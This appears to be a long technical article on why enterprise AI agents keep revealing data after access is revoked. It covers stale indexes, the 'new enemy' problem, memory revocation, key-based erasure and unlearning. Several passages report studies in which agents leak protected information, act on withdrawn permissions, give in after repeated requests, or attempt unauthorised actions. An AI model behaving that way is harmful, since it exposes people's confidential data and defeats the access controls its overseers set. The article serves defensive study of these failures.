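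A valid token doesn't override a document's permission list if the store checks the current list each time. Many agents, however, search an index with its own copy of the permissions. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a service that filters results for each user at the moment of the search, but uses permission data it collected when it indexed the documents.

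AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes a similar arrangement. The developer sends the user's email address with each search, and the service works out the user's groups from data it collected earlier. If the company removes the clerk from the payroll group at 9:00, the filter can still treat the clerk as a member after that.

In April, Microsoft (2026) warned developers who build such indexes that someone who has lost access to a document in SharePoint may still see its content until the next update. It suggested updating the index more often for sensitive documents, or starting an update whenever permissions change. For one of its storage products, Microsoft also lets developers refresh the permissions across an index without copying the documents again.

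Document stores limit how often other software can check permissions. SharePoint, for example, may allow 5,000 single permission requests an hour, according to *Understanding Access Control Lists (ACLs)* by Merge, a company that connects software products. At that rate, checking 500,000 files one by one would take 100 hours. Merge can update permissions almost immediately when a store sends it notifications of changes, but otherwise it has to check repeatedly.

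Customers of Gemini Enterprise, Google's search and agent product for companies, can choose how often it updates group memberships. Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores* also describes a quicker "incremental" update, which runs every three hours by default. It collects new and changed documents but not identity data or deletions. If the company deletes the salary table, the agent may still find the indexed copy until the next full update.

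Withdrawing a whole site from Copilot can take longer still. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* explains that SharePoint has to find and reindex every file on the site, then repeat much of this work when an administrator lifts the restriction. A change to a DLP policy takes effect faster, probably because the files already have their labels and only the rule has to reach Copilot.

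Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes an older control that limits company-wide search and Copilot to an approved list of up to 100 sites. It takes effect quickly, but people can still use Copilot with files they have opened before. If the clerk still had permission to open the salary table, this setting wouldn't stop the agent from discussing it with them.

Suppliers differ widely in what delay they consider acceptable. DataRobot's *ACL hydration*, from a company that sells software for building AI systems, describes ten minutes or longer as unacceptable. These are the delays that suppliers document:

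| Change | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| Disabling an account in SharePoint, Exchange or Teams, with continuous access evaluation | Up to 15 minutes |
| Disabling an account in a Microsoft application that waits for the token to expire | Up to 1 hour by default |
| Changing who belongs to a group in Microsoft's identity service | Up to 1 day |
| Turning on Restricted SharePoint Search | Within 1 hour |
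| Changing a DLP policy for Copilot | Up to 4 hours |
| Turning on Restricted Content Discovery for a site with over 500,000 items | Possibly more than a week |
| Updating group memberships in Gemini Enterprise | Every 30 minutes to 7 days, as the customer chooses |
| Updating SharePoint permissions through Merge | Every 24 hours at the fastest |
| Updating permissions in DataRobot | About 1 minute in early versions |

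These figures can change, and some are less reliable than they look. Merge gives one hour as its fastest interval for Google Drive, but another version of the same page gives 24 hours. Both versions give 24 hours for SharePoint. Redmond describes new DLP policies that took days to start working, which is a reason not to treat the four hours as a guarantee. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced changes to what Restricted Content Discovery hides, but not to how fast it takes effect. Atlassian's *How Teamwork Graph connector permissions are kept in sync* describes who can see a file in its Rovo agents after permissions change but gives no time for the change to take effect, so a customer would have to measure it.

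Disabling the clerk's account takes effect sooner than changing the clerk's group. If a group change is urgent, Microsoft tells administrators to revoke the user's session as well, so that the new policies apply immediately. A clerk who still works at the company then only has to sign in again.

### When the agent actually stops

A person may be able to reach the same information through an agent in several ways, and the agent stops disclosing it only when the slowest of these closes. Let *t* be the time of the administrator's change, and let *d*₁ to *d*ₖ be the delays on the *k* remaining paths. The agent stops at

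*T* = *t* + max(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₖ)

Delays that follow each other on the same path add up. Suppose the payroll clerk loses access at 9:00, and the company's agent can get salaries in three ways:

| How the agent gets the salaries | What closes the path | Time |
|---|---|---|
| It opens the salary table in the document store | The store checks the current permission list | 9:00 |
| It asks a payroll application that trusts the clerk's token | The token, issued at 8:50, expires after an hour | 9:50 |
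| It searches an index and saves the results for an hour | The index updates its permissions at 14:00, and results saved just before then expire | 15:00 |

The delays are zero, 50 minutes and six hours, so *T* is 15:00. At 9:01 the salary table's settings no longer list the clerk, so the job looks finished to the administrator. Cancelling the clerk's token closes the second path early but doesn't change *T*. If the administrator instead updates the index and deletes the saved results at 9:05, the token becomes the slowest path and the agent stops at 9:50. Cancelling the token as well brings *T* down to 9:05.

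The company could also block the clerk from using the agent until 15:00. This works even if the administrator doesn't know every path, but it is crude because the clerk loses all the agent's help for most of a day. A note in the agent's memory with no expiry date would keep a path open until somebody deleted the note.

### Private code that Copilot could still reach

A company may not know about every path to its data. *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes one that Lasso, an Israeli company that sells AI security products, found to its own data. Lasso had briefly made a repository, or collection of program files, public on GitHub by mistake, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, indexed it during that time. After Lasso made the repository private, GitHub showed visitors an error page, but Microsoft Copilot could still return its contents.

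Lasso then looked for similar cases by listing repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, picking out those that GitHub no longer showed, and searching for them among Bing's saved pages. It extracted data from 20,580 repositories, affecting 16,290 organisations, and found more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets. Lasso's examples of tests on Copilot itself are individual repositories, so these totals, which come from Bing's saved pages, show how much Copilot might have been able to reach. According to TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025), Amazon disputed that it was affected.

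Lasso (2025) notified Microsoft of the problem in November 2024. Microsoft rated it as low severity but soon removed the links to saved pages from Bing's search results and blocked public access to those pages. Copilot could still use them. On 14 January 2025, Lasso asked Copilot for code from another repository that was no longer on GitHub, and Copilot provided it. Somebody who checked by hand would have found neither the GitHub page nor Bing's saved copy, and would reasonably have thought the code was no longer available.

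The case involved material from the public web, so it doesn't show that Copilot ignores permissions on a company's internal files. Anybody could also have copied the code while it was public. Lasso advised the affected organisations to replace any exposed keys, which was right because making a repository private again doesn't protect a key that somebody has already copied.

### Sending changes to every service

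An identity service can shorten the delay by notifying document stores as soon as something changes. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) compares this with two older methods. In one, the store checks with the identity service whether a token is still valid. In the other, the identity service depends on the application that holds the token to report that it has been revoked. Under continuous access evaluation, Microsoft's identity service and the stores notify each other directly of security changes.

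If an administrator revokes the clerk's session, the identity service notifies SharePoint. When the clerk's application next presents its token, SharePoint rejects it even though it hasn't expired, and the application must request a new one. The identity service then checks the clerk's situation again and requires a fresh sign-in. Microsoft bases this exchange on a standard from the OpenID Foundation, which other companies can also use to share such signals between their services.

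This works well if the clerk leaves the company, but less well if the clerk only changes jobs within it. Microsoft's list of urgent events includes a disabled account, a new password and a high risk that an attacker has taken over the account. It doesn't include removal from a group, so that change can take up to a day. Microsoft has cut the delay to two hours for some policy updates. It lets tokens last up to 28 hours under this system because it relies on the notices instead of the expiry time.

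Continuous access evaluation also doesn't cover guest accounts, which companies often give to outsiders such as lawyers. If several people are editing a document together, someone who has lost access may be able to keep editing until they close it. The system works only in applications that support it. Microsoft made it generally available in January 2022, but Wong (2025) didn't announce support in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's product for software teams, until August 2025, and by 20 November only some customers had it. Without it, a person could keep using Azure DevOps for up to an hour after an administrator disabled their account.

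### Checking permissions at the source

An agent can avoid stale copies by searching the original document store each time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), the October 2026 update retired the connectors that administrators used to copy company files into ChatGPT. Apps now read from Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams in real time. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* tells administrators to test a permitted and a restricted item after each policy change, using fresh requests. An old chat would be a poor test because it might still contain text from before the change.

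Microsoft offers developers a choice between these designs. Their agents can retrieve text that stays in SharePoint, with its current permissions and sensitivity labels, or search an index that initially supports fewer of those controls.

Google Cloud warns, however, that live searches may give worse results than an index, because the index can organise the text for searching in advance. Live searches also stop working when the original store is unavailable. A compromise is to find documents with the index and then check permissions in the original store before the model reads any of them. The agent needs to check only the few documents it will use, but each check adds a little time.

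The company also has to decide what happens when a check fails. Microsoft's search service returns an error if it can't evaluate the permissions, so employees get no results. Merge has described its approach as "fail-open", meaning that it continues to supply data even when an update fails. That's a sensible way to keep the agent useful for questions about the staff handbook, but with the salary table it would be better for the agent to stop answering for an hour than to rely on old permissions.

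### When old permissions meet new text

A more serious problem can occur when an agent receives a file's new text before it receives an earlier permission change. Suppose the HR director removes the payroll clerk from a file's permission list at 9:00. At 9:05, believing that the clerk can no longer see the file, the director has the finance chief add next year's bonuses. At 9:10 the clerk asks the agent about the file. If the agent has the new text but still uses the old permission list, it can disclose the bonuses to the clerk.

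Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, call this the "new enemy" problem. Zanzibar is the system that stores and checks permissions for Google products such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. It keeps copies of its data in more than 30 places around the world, so one copy can briefly be older than another.

Checking the latest permissions every time would solve the problem, but Pang and colleagues explain that distant computers would then have to exchange data before each decision, which would be slower and would fail more often when connections broke. Zanzibar instead makes sure that the permission data is at least as new as the document's content.

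When somebody changes a document, the application gets a marker from Zanzibar containing the current time, and stores it with the new version. It sends the marker back whenever it later checks who may read that version. Let *r* be the time when the director removed the clerk, *c* the time on the marker for the new text, and *s* the time of the permission data that Zanzibar uses for the check. The rule is

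*s* ≥ *c*

The director removed the clerk before the finance chief added the bonuses, so *r* < *c*. Therefore *r* < *s*, and the check must include the removal. The clerk might still be able to read the old version briefly, but can't read the bonuses.

Zanzibar can therefore answer most checks from a nearby copy. During one week in December 2018, checks with markers more than ten seconds old outnumbered those with newer markers by about a hundred to one. Even at the slowest point of that week, half of the checks with older markers took no more than about 3 milliseconds, and 99.9% took no more than about 93 milliseconds. Checks with newer markers were slower because they often had to contact another region. These differences matter because a search can require hundreds of checks. If Zanzibar didn't answer, an application would have to deny access to everyone. Over three years, Zanzibar was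 available more than 99.999% of the time.

Agents that use copied indexes can have the same problem. Suppose a Gemini Enterprise customer updates documents every three hours but group memberships only once a day. If the company removes the clerk from the payroll group just after the daily update, the bonuses can reach the index long before the clerk's removal does. An index could apply Zanzibar's rule by recording when each document last changed and withholding it until the permission data, including group memberships, is at least that recent. Newly edited documents would then be unavailable for a while, even to people allowed to read them.

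### Checking again just before delivery

Even a correct permission check at the start can be out of date by the time the agent finishes. Suppose the HR director asks the agent at 8:58 to prepare a long salary report and send it to the payroll clerk. The agent reads the salary table at 8:59, which the participant rule allows because the clerk can still open the table. The clerk loses access at 9:00, and the report is ready at 9:18.

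A second check just before delivery would catch the change. Zhou and Zhang note that a withdrawn approval or a changed contact can invalidate a message already waiting to be sent. The software would therefore have to confirm that every current recipient is allowed to read each source used in the report. To do this, it needs a record of those sources, which information-flow control can provide.

To save time, the software can also record which version of the permissions allowed the work to start. If the agent began under version 1 and the administrator's change created version 2, the software must check again before sending anything. The second check doesn't help if it uses the same old copy of the permission list as the first, so it should go to the original store even if the earlier search used an index.

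Many agents display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the permission check has to happen before the first word appears, and revoking permission later can only cut off the rest. With email, the mail service can hold a sensitive message for a few minutes and check permissions again before releasing it. This slightly delays the message for legitimate recipients, but an administrator can still stop it by revoking permission during those minutes.

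## What happens to what the agent has already taken in?

Suppose the payroll clerk has moved to another department, an administrator has taken the clerk off the salary table's permission list, and the change has reached every index and token. The agent can no longer open the table for the clerk. But it has spent months answering the clerk's payroll questions, so salaries may remain in several other places:

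| Where the salaries remain | What removal takes |
|---|---|
| The context of an open chat | Building the next prompt without them |
| Saved conversations | Deleting the messages, or keeping them out of the clerk's and the agent's reach |
| Agent memory | Deleting or blocking every note that contains them |
| Summaries and indexes made from the table | Finding everything the agent made from the table, then deleting it or making it again without the salaries |
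| The weights of a model trained on the table | Withdrawing the model, retraining it or trying to make it unlearn |

In this case the agent should withhold its notes from the clerk but keep them for the HR director. If the agent should never have read the table, the company has to erase the notes for everybody.

### The open conversation

A language model doesn't normally store a conversation between answers, so the agent's software sends it the whole context again each time. The software can remove the salary table from an open chat by leaving the table out of the next prompt.

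*RAMPART* (Tomczak, 2026) describes software that makes it easy to remove material from an agent's prompt. The software stores instructions, tool descriptions and notes as separate blocks and assembles the prompt from them before every call to the model, so deleting a block takes effect at the next call. In one test, a model called a tool in every attempt while the prompt contained the tool's description, and in none after the software removed the description.

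Tomczak used small open models, and a tool description is easier to remove than a confidential fact. If the agent told the clerk at 8:55 what a colleague earns, deleting the table from the context at 9:00 leaves that answer in the conversation, so the software has to remove the answer too. RAMPART can delete every block that a particular run added, which would remove the salaries along with any harmless work from the same run.

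Some services also save the model's processed form of a context so that they don't have to compute it again. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which a model made different decisions when the software reused this saved form than when it processed the same visible text afresh. The saved form carried information from its original context. After removing confidential text, the software should therefore discard the saved form as well.

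### Saved conversations

When the clerk reopens last month's chat, the software loads the old messages back into the context, including any salaries they contain. Checking the salary table's permission list doesn't prevent this, because the agent isn't opening the table.

The company can delete those messages or, if it has to keep them for auditors or a court case, move them to an archive that neither the clerk nor the clerk's agent can open. The clerk has already read the messages and may have copied them, so deleting or archiving them mainly stops the agent from using the salaries in new answers.

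Agents that work on long tasks may also save checkpoints, which are copies of their state that let them resume after a crash. Restoring Monday's checkpoint on Friday can bring back the salaries and a note that the clerk is allowed to see them. Deleting the conversation doesn't remove the checkpoint.

### Facts that a memory system has marked as revoked

Agent memory is harder to clean up than a chat because the agent chooses what to write there, often in its own words. Researchers have also paid less attention to removing memories. The 435 works reviewed in *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling or giving it up.

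Some memory systems keep a fact after it stops being valid and mark it as revoked, so a company can later check what information the agent had at the time. But the model can still receive revoked facts unless the software checks for the mark when retrieving them.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this with five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee). They gave each system an old policy and a new one that contradicted it. In one scenario, the old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one forbade it. A model then received whatever the memory system returned for an ordinary question, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. There were nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

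The researchers first supplied plain text that mentioned the change of policy and left each system to process it. None of the five reliably enforced the revocation:

- cognee, langmem and mem0 never recorded it.
- Zep recorded it in six of the nine scenarios but did not show applications which facts it had revoked, so they could not filter them out.
- Graphiti recorded it in four scenarios and showed the mark, but still returned the revoked facts by default.

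To measure the effect on the models, the researchers then wrote the policies into memory themselves, with the old one correctly marked wherever the system allowed it. Two configurations returned the old policy: Graphiti with its default settings, and mem0 with its filter for expired facts switched off. Both ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario, perhaps because the old policies used more absolute wording. These are the combined results for the two:

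| Defence | Trials in which the agent took the unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output filter on the chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that removes revoked facts at the store | 0% |

The instruction helped little because nothing in the context showed the model which policy was out of date. The output filter missed many unsafe actions even though it had the text of the revoked policies to compare against, which a company's filter might not have. The filter at the store worked because the model never received the old policy. mem0 applies such a filter by default, so its customers face this problem only if they switch the filter off.

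More capable models were not consistently safer. The rate without a defence ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. Agents took the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials where the prompt forbade it and 81.0% of trials where it didn't. The two groups used different scenarios, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference.

All this concerned outdated policies, not withdrawn access rights. An outdated policy is wrong for everybody, but a colleague's salary is still correct after the clerk loses access to it, and the HR director is still allowed to ask for it. A company therefore can't use the 43.1% to estimate how often an agent would reveal salaries to the clerk. To handle withdrawn access, the filter would have to check who is asking as well as whether the fact is still valid.

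An agent's memory can fail for the same reason. If a company records that the clerk has lost access, but the memory software doesn't check that record, the agent can keep using its notes about salaries. The software has to check the record every time it reads from memory.

Shen and colleagues built a guard that does this for outdated facts. It withholds facts marked as revoked, and it also looks for pairs of facts that contradict each other and withholds the older one. The second step can work when the memory system hasn't marked anything, but it sometimes withholds current facts. That step would not help with the salaries, because no newer fact contradicts them.

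### When the agent saves its own conclusions

The filter at the store stops working once an agent has saved a conclusion based on the revoked fact. In a further test with Graphiti, Shen and colleagues used the runs in which a first agent had chosen the unsafe action and stored its decision as a new fact. A second agent then worked on a related task with the filter on and took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, although the same filter had earlier reduced the rate to zero. The filter removed the old policy but not the first agent's decision, which was a new fact with no revocation mark.

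The effect was much smaller when the researchers passed the decision through Graphiti's normal process for adding memories. Graphiti kept the decision as a current fact in only 22 of 358 runs, and the second agent took the unsafe action in 7.5% of all runs. The risk is therefore greatest for companies that deliberately save what their agents decide.

Similarly, after reading the confidential salary table, an agent might note that "the northern team earns more than the southern team". A filter that blocks the table won't catch this note unless the software has recorded that the note came from the table, as information-flow control does.

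*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such records to detect notes based on revoked sources. Each source has a counter that starts at zero and rises by one whenever the owner revokes or corrects the source. When the agent writes a note, the software saves the current counter of every source behind it, including the sources of any earlier notes the agent used.

Let *O(m)* be the set of sources behind note *m*. For each source *s*, let *c(s)* be its current counter and *c*ₘ*(s)* the value saved with the note. The note is still valid only if

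*c*ₘ*(s)* = *c(s)* for every *s* in *O(m)*

Suppose the salary table's counter was zero when the agent wrote the note about the two teams. When the company revokes the table, the counter becomes one and no longer matches the zero recorded with the note. The software compares the two values whenever it loads a copy of the note, so the company doesn't have to find every copy on the day of the revocation. Restoring Monday's checkpoint doesn't make the note valid again, because the current counters are stored outside the checkpoints.

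ClawMMU is only a design so far. Its main purpose is to stop untrusted text from directing an agent's actions, and Hu and colleagues don't promise that it keeps anything confidential. When a note fails the comparison, the software treats it as new, untrusted material, which the model may still read. To protect salaries, the software would have to withhold the note instead.

The counter also applies to everybody, so raising it when the clerk changes jobs would invalidate the HR director's notes too. When a change affects only one person, the software should instead check whether that person is on the current permission list of every source for the note.

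### Erasing data by destroying its key

A company that wants to delete the salaries has to deal with copies it can't easily see. A database may leave deleted text in unused parts of its file, and backups contain the old version. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane found in *Forget the Lineage* (2026) that when a user deleted a memory, the version of mem0 they examined copied the old text into a history table.

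A common solution is to encrypt every item with its own key. Destroying the key makes every copy of the item unreadable, including those in backups. But an agent's summary of the item has a separate key and stays readable.

Ameur and colleagues make the summary's key depend on the keys of its sources. In simplified form,

*k*ₛ = *H*(*k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₘ, *r*)

Here *k*ₛ is the summary's key, *k*₁ to *k*ₘ are the keys of its sources, *r* is a secret value belonging to the summary, and *H* is a function that nobody can reverse in practice. The software computes *k*ₛ when it needs to read the summary. If the company destroys *k*₁, the software can no longer compute *k*ₛ or the key of anything the agent made from the summary. Nobody needs to find those items first.

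The software also has to determine the sources. Like Fides, it counts everything in the context as a source. A looser version that counted only the three most similar items erased far less but left traces of 3 of the 35 secrets in the test.

For that test, the researchers planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a small model write summaries and facts from them. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker all the stored files and the current keys:

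| Method of deletion | Secrets the attacker recovered at least in part |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 of 35 |
| Separate key for each item | 22 of 35 |
| Keys that depend on the source keys | 0 of 35 |

The 22 secrets remained in the model's own notes, which contained 14 of them exactly and only the topic of the other 8. A larger model copied secrets more often. With that model, 67 of 71 secrets were still at least partly recoverable under separate keys, and again none were under the new scheme.

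The scheme also erases notes unrelated to the secret. The agent in the main test had often seen more than a hundred messages, directly or through earlier summaries, by the time it wrote a note. When the researchers deleted a random 1% of the messages, the scheme erased 74.8% of the notes.

The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attacks. If a note depends on *f* messages and the company deletes a share *p* of all messages at random, the chance of losing the note is about

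1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*

With *p* = 1%, a note that depends on 100 messages has a 63% chance of disappearing, while one that depends on four has a 4% chance. The researchers therefore had the model write notes from four messages at a time, without reading its earlier notes. On two of the conversations, this reduced the loss from 64.4% to 3.9%, and the agent also answered questions better.

Short extracts suit a chat history better than work that combines documents. Erasing the salary table, for example, will always erase the severance bill.

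The agent can also rewrite lost notes from the messages that remain. In the test with the larger model, deleting 1% of the messages reduced the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting the notes brought it back to 27.9. The questions covered only information in the remaining messages.

Destroying a key doesn't help if somebody repeated the secret in another message or copied the note out of the system beforehand. It also makes the data unreadable for everybody, so the scheme would suit a company that must erase a former employee's records, but not one that only wants to hide salaries from the payroll clerk.

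### Can a model keep track of changing permissions?

Companies could avoid much of this machinery if an agent noticed that permissions had changed and adjusted its answers. *GateMem* (2026) tested this with 91 long simulated histories from hospitals, offices, schools and households. In each one, several people shared an agent, their permissions changed, and some of them asked it to forget things. These are the results for the office histories with GPT-5.4:

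| What the agent used as memory | Requests it answered properly | Failures to withhold protected information | Failures after a deletion request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history, in the prompt | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| Retrieved passages | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| Retrieved passages with permission information | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| mem0 | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% |

In some of the failures, the agent revealed nothing but gave the wrong kind of response. Even so, no system combined useful answers with reliable protection. Yes-or-no questions were effective at recovering deleted information, because an agent that wouldn't repeat a deleted instruction might still confirm it. *GateMem* examined only what agents said, so an agent that passed could still have the deleted text in its database.

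*CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of a model and agent software in groups whose members, roles and connections could change. Every scenario included an attempt to get protected information. The agents disclosed some of that information in 29% to 96% of trials, depending on the combination.

The agents received notices of the changes, so missing information doesn't explain the failures. The researchers sorted 795 failures that followed a change into four kinds:

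| What the agent did | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Continued earlier work or relied on old memories as if nothing had changed | 29.9% |
| Treated a new permission as broader than it was | 25.5% |
| Trusted restricted content because it came from a familiar source | 25.2% |
| Acted as if a withdrawn permission still applied | 19.4% |

A payroll clerk might have asked for a weekly salary report in May, and the agent might keep sending it after the clerk has left payroll. This is the most common kind of failure, and a company would miss it by testing only whether the agent refuses a direct request from the clerk.

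A safety instruction had very uneven effects. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, it reduced the disclosure rate from 82.7% to 58.7% in the OpenClaw software but left it at 96.2% in Hermes. Chen and colleagues found that agents in Hermes sometimes refused at first but gave in after repeated requests.

Part of the difficulty is that you can't always tell from who has access now who will still have it after someone is removed. Suppose a company's rule is that people lose access if the person who gave it to them loses theirs. The HR director lets the finance chief share the salary table, and the finance chief shares it with the clerk. If the director then removes the finance chief, the clerk loses access too, unless the director had also given the clerk access directly. Before the removal, the same people can open the table either way.

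Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* that, among *N* people other than the owner, at least 2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2) situations can look the same today but lead to different permissions after later changes. For ten people, that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. A note such as "the clerk may see salaries" doesn't contain the information the agent would need to tell these situations apart.

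Models were tested on pairs of such cases, and a pair counted as correct only if the model got both right. With the full history of grants and removals, GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs. With a summary of at most 256 tokens, it solved none, because the summary was identical for both cases in each pair.

When two open models had to keep their own records of permissions as changes arrived, Qwen3.6 solved 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma 4 solved 61. With an exact record supplied by the researchers, they solved 94 and 88. The models lost information even though the exact record would have fitted in the space they had for notes.

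In a separate test, Qwen3.6 attempted eight unauthorised actions, and software that only advised the model let all eight go ahead. In another set of runs, the model again attempted eight, and software that checked each action against the exact record of permissions blocked them all. Ordinary software should therefore keep this record, and the agent should consult it before each disclosure, even if the agent's own notes seem to contain the answer.

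### Models trained on company documents

Some companies fine-tune an existing model (train it further) on their own documents. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The model can then reproduce or paraphrase a confidential document without retrieving it, so there is no retrieval for a permission check to block.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply their rule to the whole model. A person may use it only if they may read every document in its training data. If *D* is the set of training documents and *R(d)*, as before, the readers of document *d*, then person *u* may use the model only if

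*u* ∈ *R(d)* for every *d* in *D*

Adding documents to the training data makes the model more knowledgeable but can reduce the number of people who may use it. The example company has three sensible choices:

| Training documents | People who may use the model | Documents × people |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook | All four employees | 4 |
| Handbook, salary table | HR director, finance chief, payroll clerk | 6 |
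| Handbook, salary table, restructuring plan | HR director, finance chief | 6 |

An administrator who knows who should use the model can select the documents that all of them may read. Otherwise, software can look for a good combination of people and documents. Mathematicians call a combination in which every person may read every document a biclique. Bhatt and colleagues look for one in which the number of documents multiplied by the number of people is large.

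Finding the largest one can take far too long in a big company, so the software uses a shortcut. For each distinct permission list, it collects all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It then chooses the combination of people and documents with the largest product. Microsoft offers an early version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which trains models on a company's own data.

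The rule works only while permissions stay the same, and the paper leaves changing permissions to future work. If the company trains a model on the handbook and the salary table, and the payroll clerk then changes jobs, the company has to stop the clerk from using the model. An administrator can do this quickly, but the clerk also loses access to what the model learned from the handbook. To restore that access, the company needs a second model trained without the salary table.

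Withdrawing a document from everybody is harder. If the board decides that no model may use the restructuring plan, the company has to take the model out of service and retrain it without the plan. The company can then be sure that the plan is not in the weights, provided that no summary of it remains in the training data. But retraining can be expensive, and the company may have to do it every time a document's status changes.

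Unlearning methods try to avoid this by adjusting the weights so that the model forgets particular information. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether such methods removed facts or only hid them. They retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information had still been in the weights.

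An ordinary employee can't retrain the company's model, but information can also return by accident. In another study from 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues compressed models after unlearning, as developers often do to make them cheaper to run. Models that had undergone unlearning with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21% of the forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after it. Newer methods may do better, but a company should test the exact version of the model it runs before relying on unlearning to protect the restructuring plan.

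Keeping the company's data in a separate part of the model is more dependable. Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Deleting the adapter removes everything the model learned from the company's documents. The Allen Institute for AI's FlexOlmo, released in 2025, extends this idea by letting different organisations train separate components of a model on their own data. Whoever runs the model can leave out a component without retraining the rest.

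The company could train one component of the model on the handbook and another on the salary table, then switch off the second when the clerk asks a question. This works only if the salary table never influenced the first component, for example through later training of the whole model. Removal is also only as precise as the division between components. If one component contains everything from the human resources department, withdrawing a single file means switching off or retraining the whole component. A separate component for each file would make removal exact, but the company would have to train and run thousands of components.

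## How do organisations set, delegate and test these rules?

All these controls depend on decisions that people have to make and keep up to date. Software can enforce a permission list, but somebody has to tell it that the payroll clerk has changed jobs. The order of the work matters too, because a rule about "Highly Confidential" documents does nothing until somebody has applied that label. A sensible sequence for the example company looks like this:

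| Step | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| List the agents | Agent builders, with a check by the security team | Which agents can reach the HR site? |
| Repair permissions | Document owner | Who should be able to open the restructuring plan? |
| Classify documents | Document owner, using the compliance officer's labels | Is the plan "Highly Confidential"? |
| Write rules | Compliance officer | May an agent summarise files with that label? |
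| Try the rules in simulation | Security team | How much ordinary work would they block? |
| Enforce them | Compliance officer | Is that cost acceptable? |
| Watch | Security team | Which alerts need an investigation? |
| Respond to a leak | Security team, then document owner | What has to stop now, and how bad is the harm? |

A security team can see that 4,000 people have access to a file, but only the file's owner is likely to know whether that is a mistake. Agent builders have an obvious reason to want more access for their agents, so they shouldn't be the ones who approve it.

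### What each agent can reach

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, begins its checklist with an inventory of every agent, including pilots. For each agent, the inventory lists an accountable owner, the business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take.

OpenAI suggests three measures for comparing the agents on the list. An agent's "reachable surface" is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible when the security controls are working. Its "maximum completed effect" is the most serious thing it can do before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

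Here is how two of the example company's agents might compare:

| | HR director's assistant | Overnight payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Plan, salary table and handbook; drafts emails to anyone | Salary table; sends email |
| Main control | The director approves every email | Email can go only to the outside payroll bureau |
| Effective blast radius | An outsider gets the plan if the director misses it in a draft | The bureau gets salary data it doesn't need |
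| Maximum completed effect | An unsent draft | The whole salary table at another company |

The payroll agent can read less, but it can take more actions without anyone checking them. A company that ranked its agents only by what they can read would probably fail to review the payroll agent first, as it should.

OpenAI points out that requiring approval for emails can't undo a sensitive read or prevent disclosure by another permitted route. If the HR director's assistant can also search the web, it could put the name of the northern sales office into a search query, and its maximum completed effect would then include a disclosure. The inventory entry also goes out of date when a tool changes. An update may let a connection that only reads data today send it as well, so OpenAI recommends blocking new functions until their owner has reviewed them.

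### How many companies have done the groundwork

Software can now do part of the tedious work of repairing permissions. Microsoft made its SharePoint Admin Agent generally available in November 2026. An administrator can type "Find overshared sites in my tenant" (a tenant is one organisation's Microsoft 365 environment) and get a prioritised list. The agent can also list sites without an owner, which are harder to fix because administrators have nobody to ask who should have access.

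Two surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies haven't got this far. Syskit, which sells software for governing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. In this survey, which Poireault reported, 43% had completed a thorough permission review before deploying AI tools, and the rest had done a partial review or none. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of five or six percentage points. Only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. Another finding was that 9% let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it, which is how the financial officer's agent in Slack came to reveal executive salaries.

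Of the same respondents, 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any given moment, but only 4% could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. Such delays are hard to reconcile with the knowledge respondents claimed, although both answers could be true because a formal report takes time to prepare.

The other survey is from CoreView, which also sells software for managing Microsoft 365. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot, but doesn't give the sample size. Of those, 73% cited the risk that AI could bring up confidential information. That is about half of all the organisations, so the usual headline that two-thirds stopped over confidentiality is somewhat too strong. The answer also depended on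 who answered for the company, with three-quarters of top executives saying they had ordered a delay, compared with 60% of managers.

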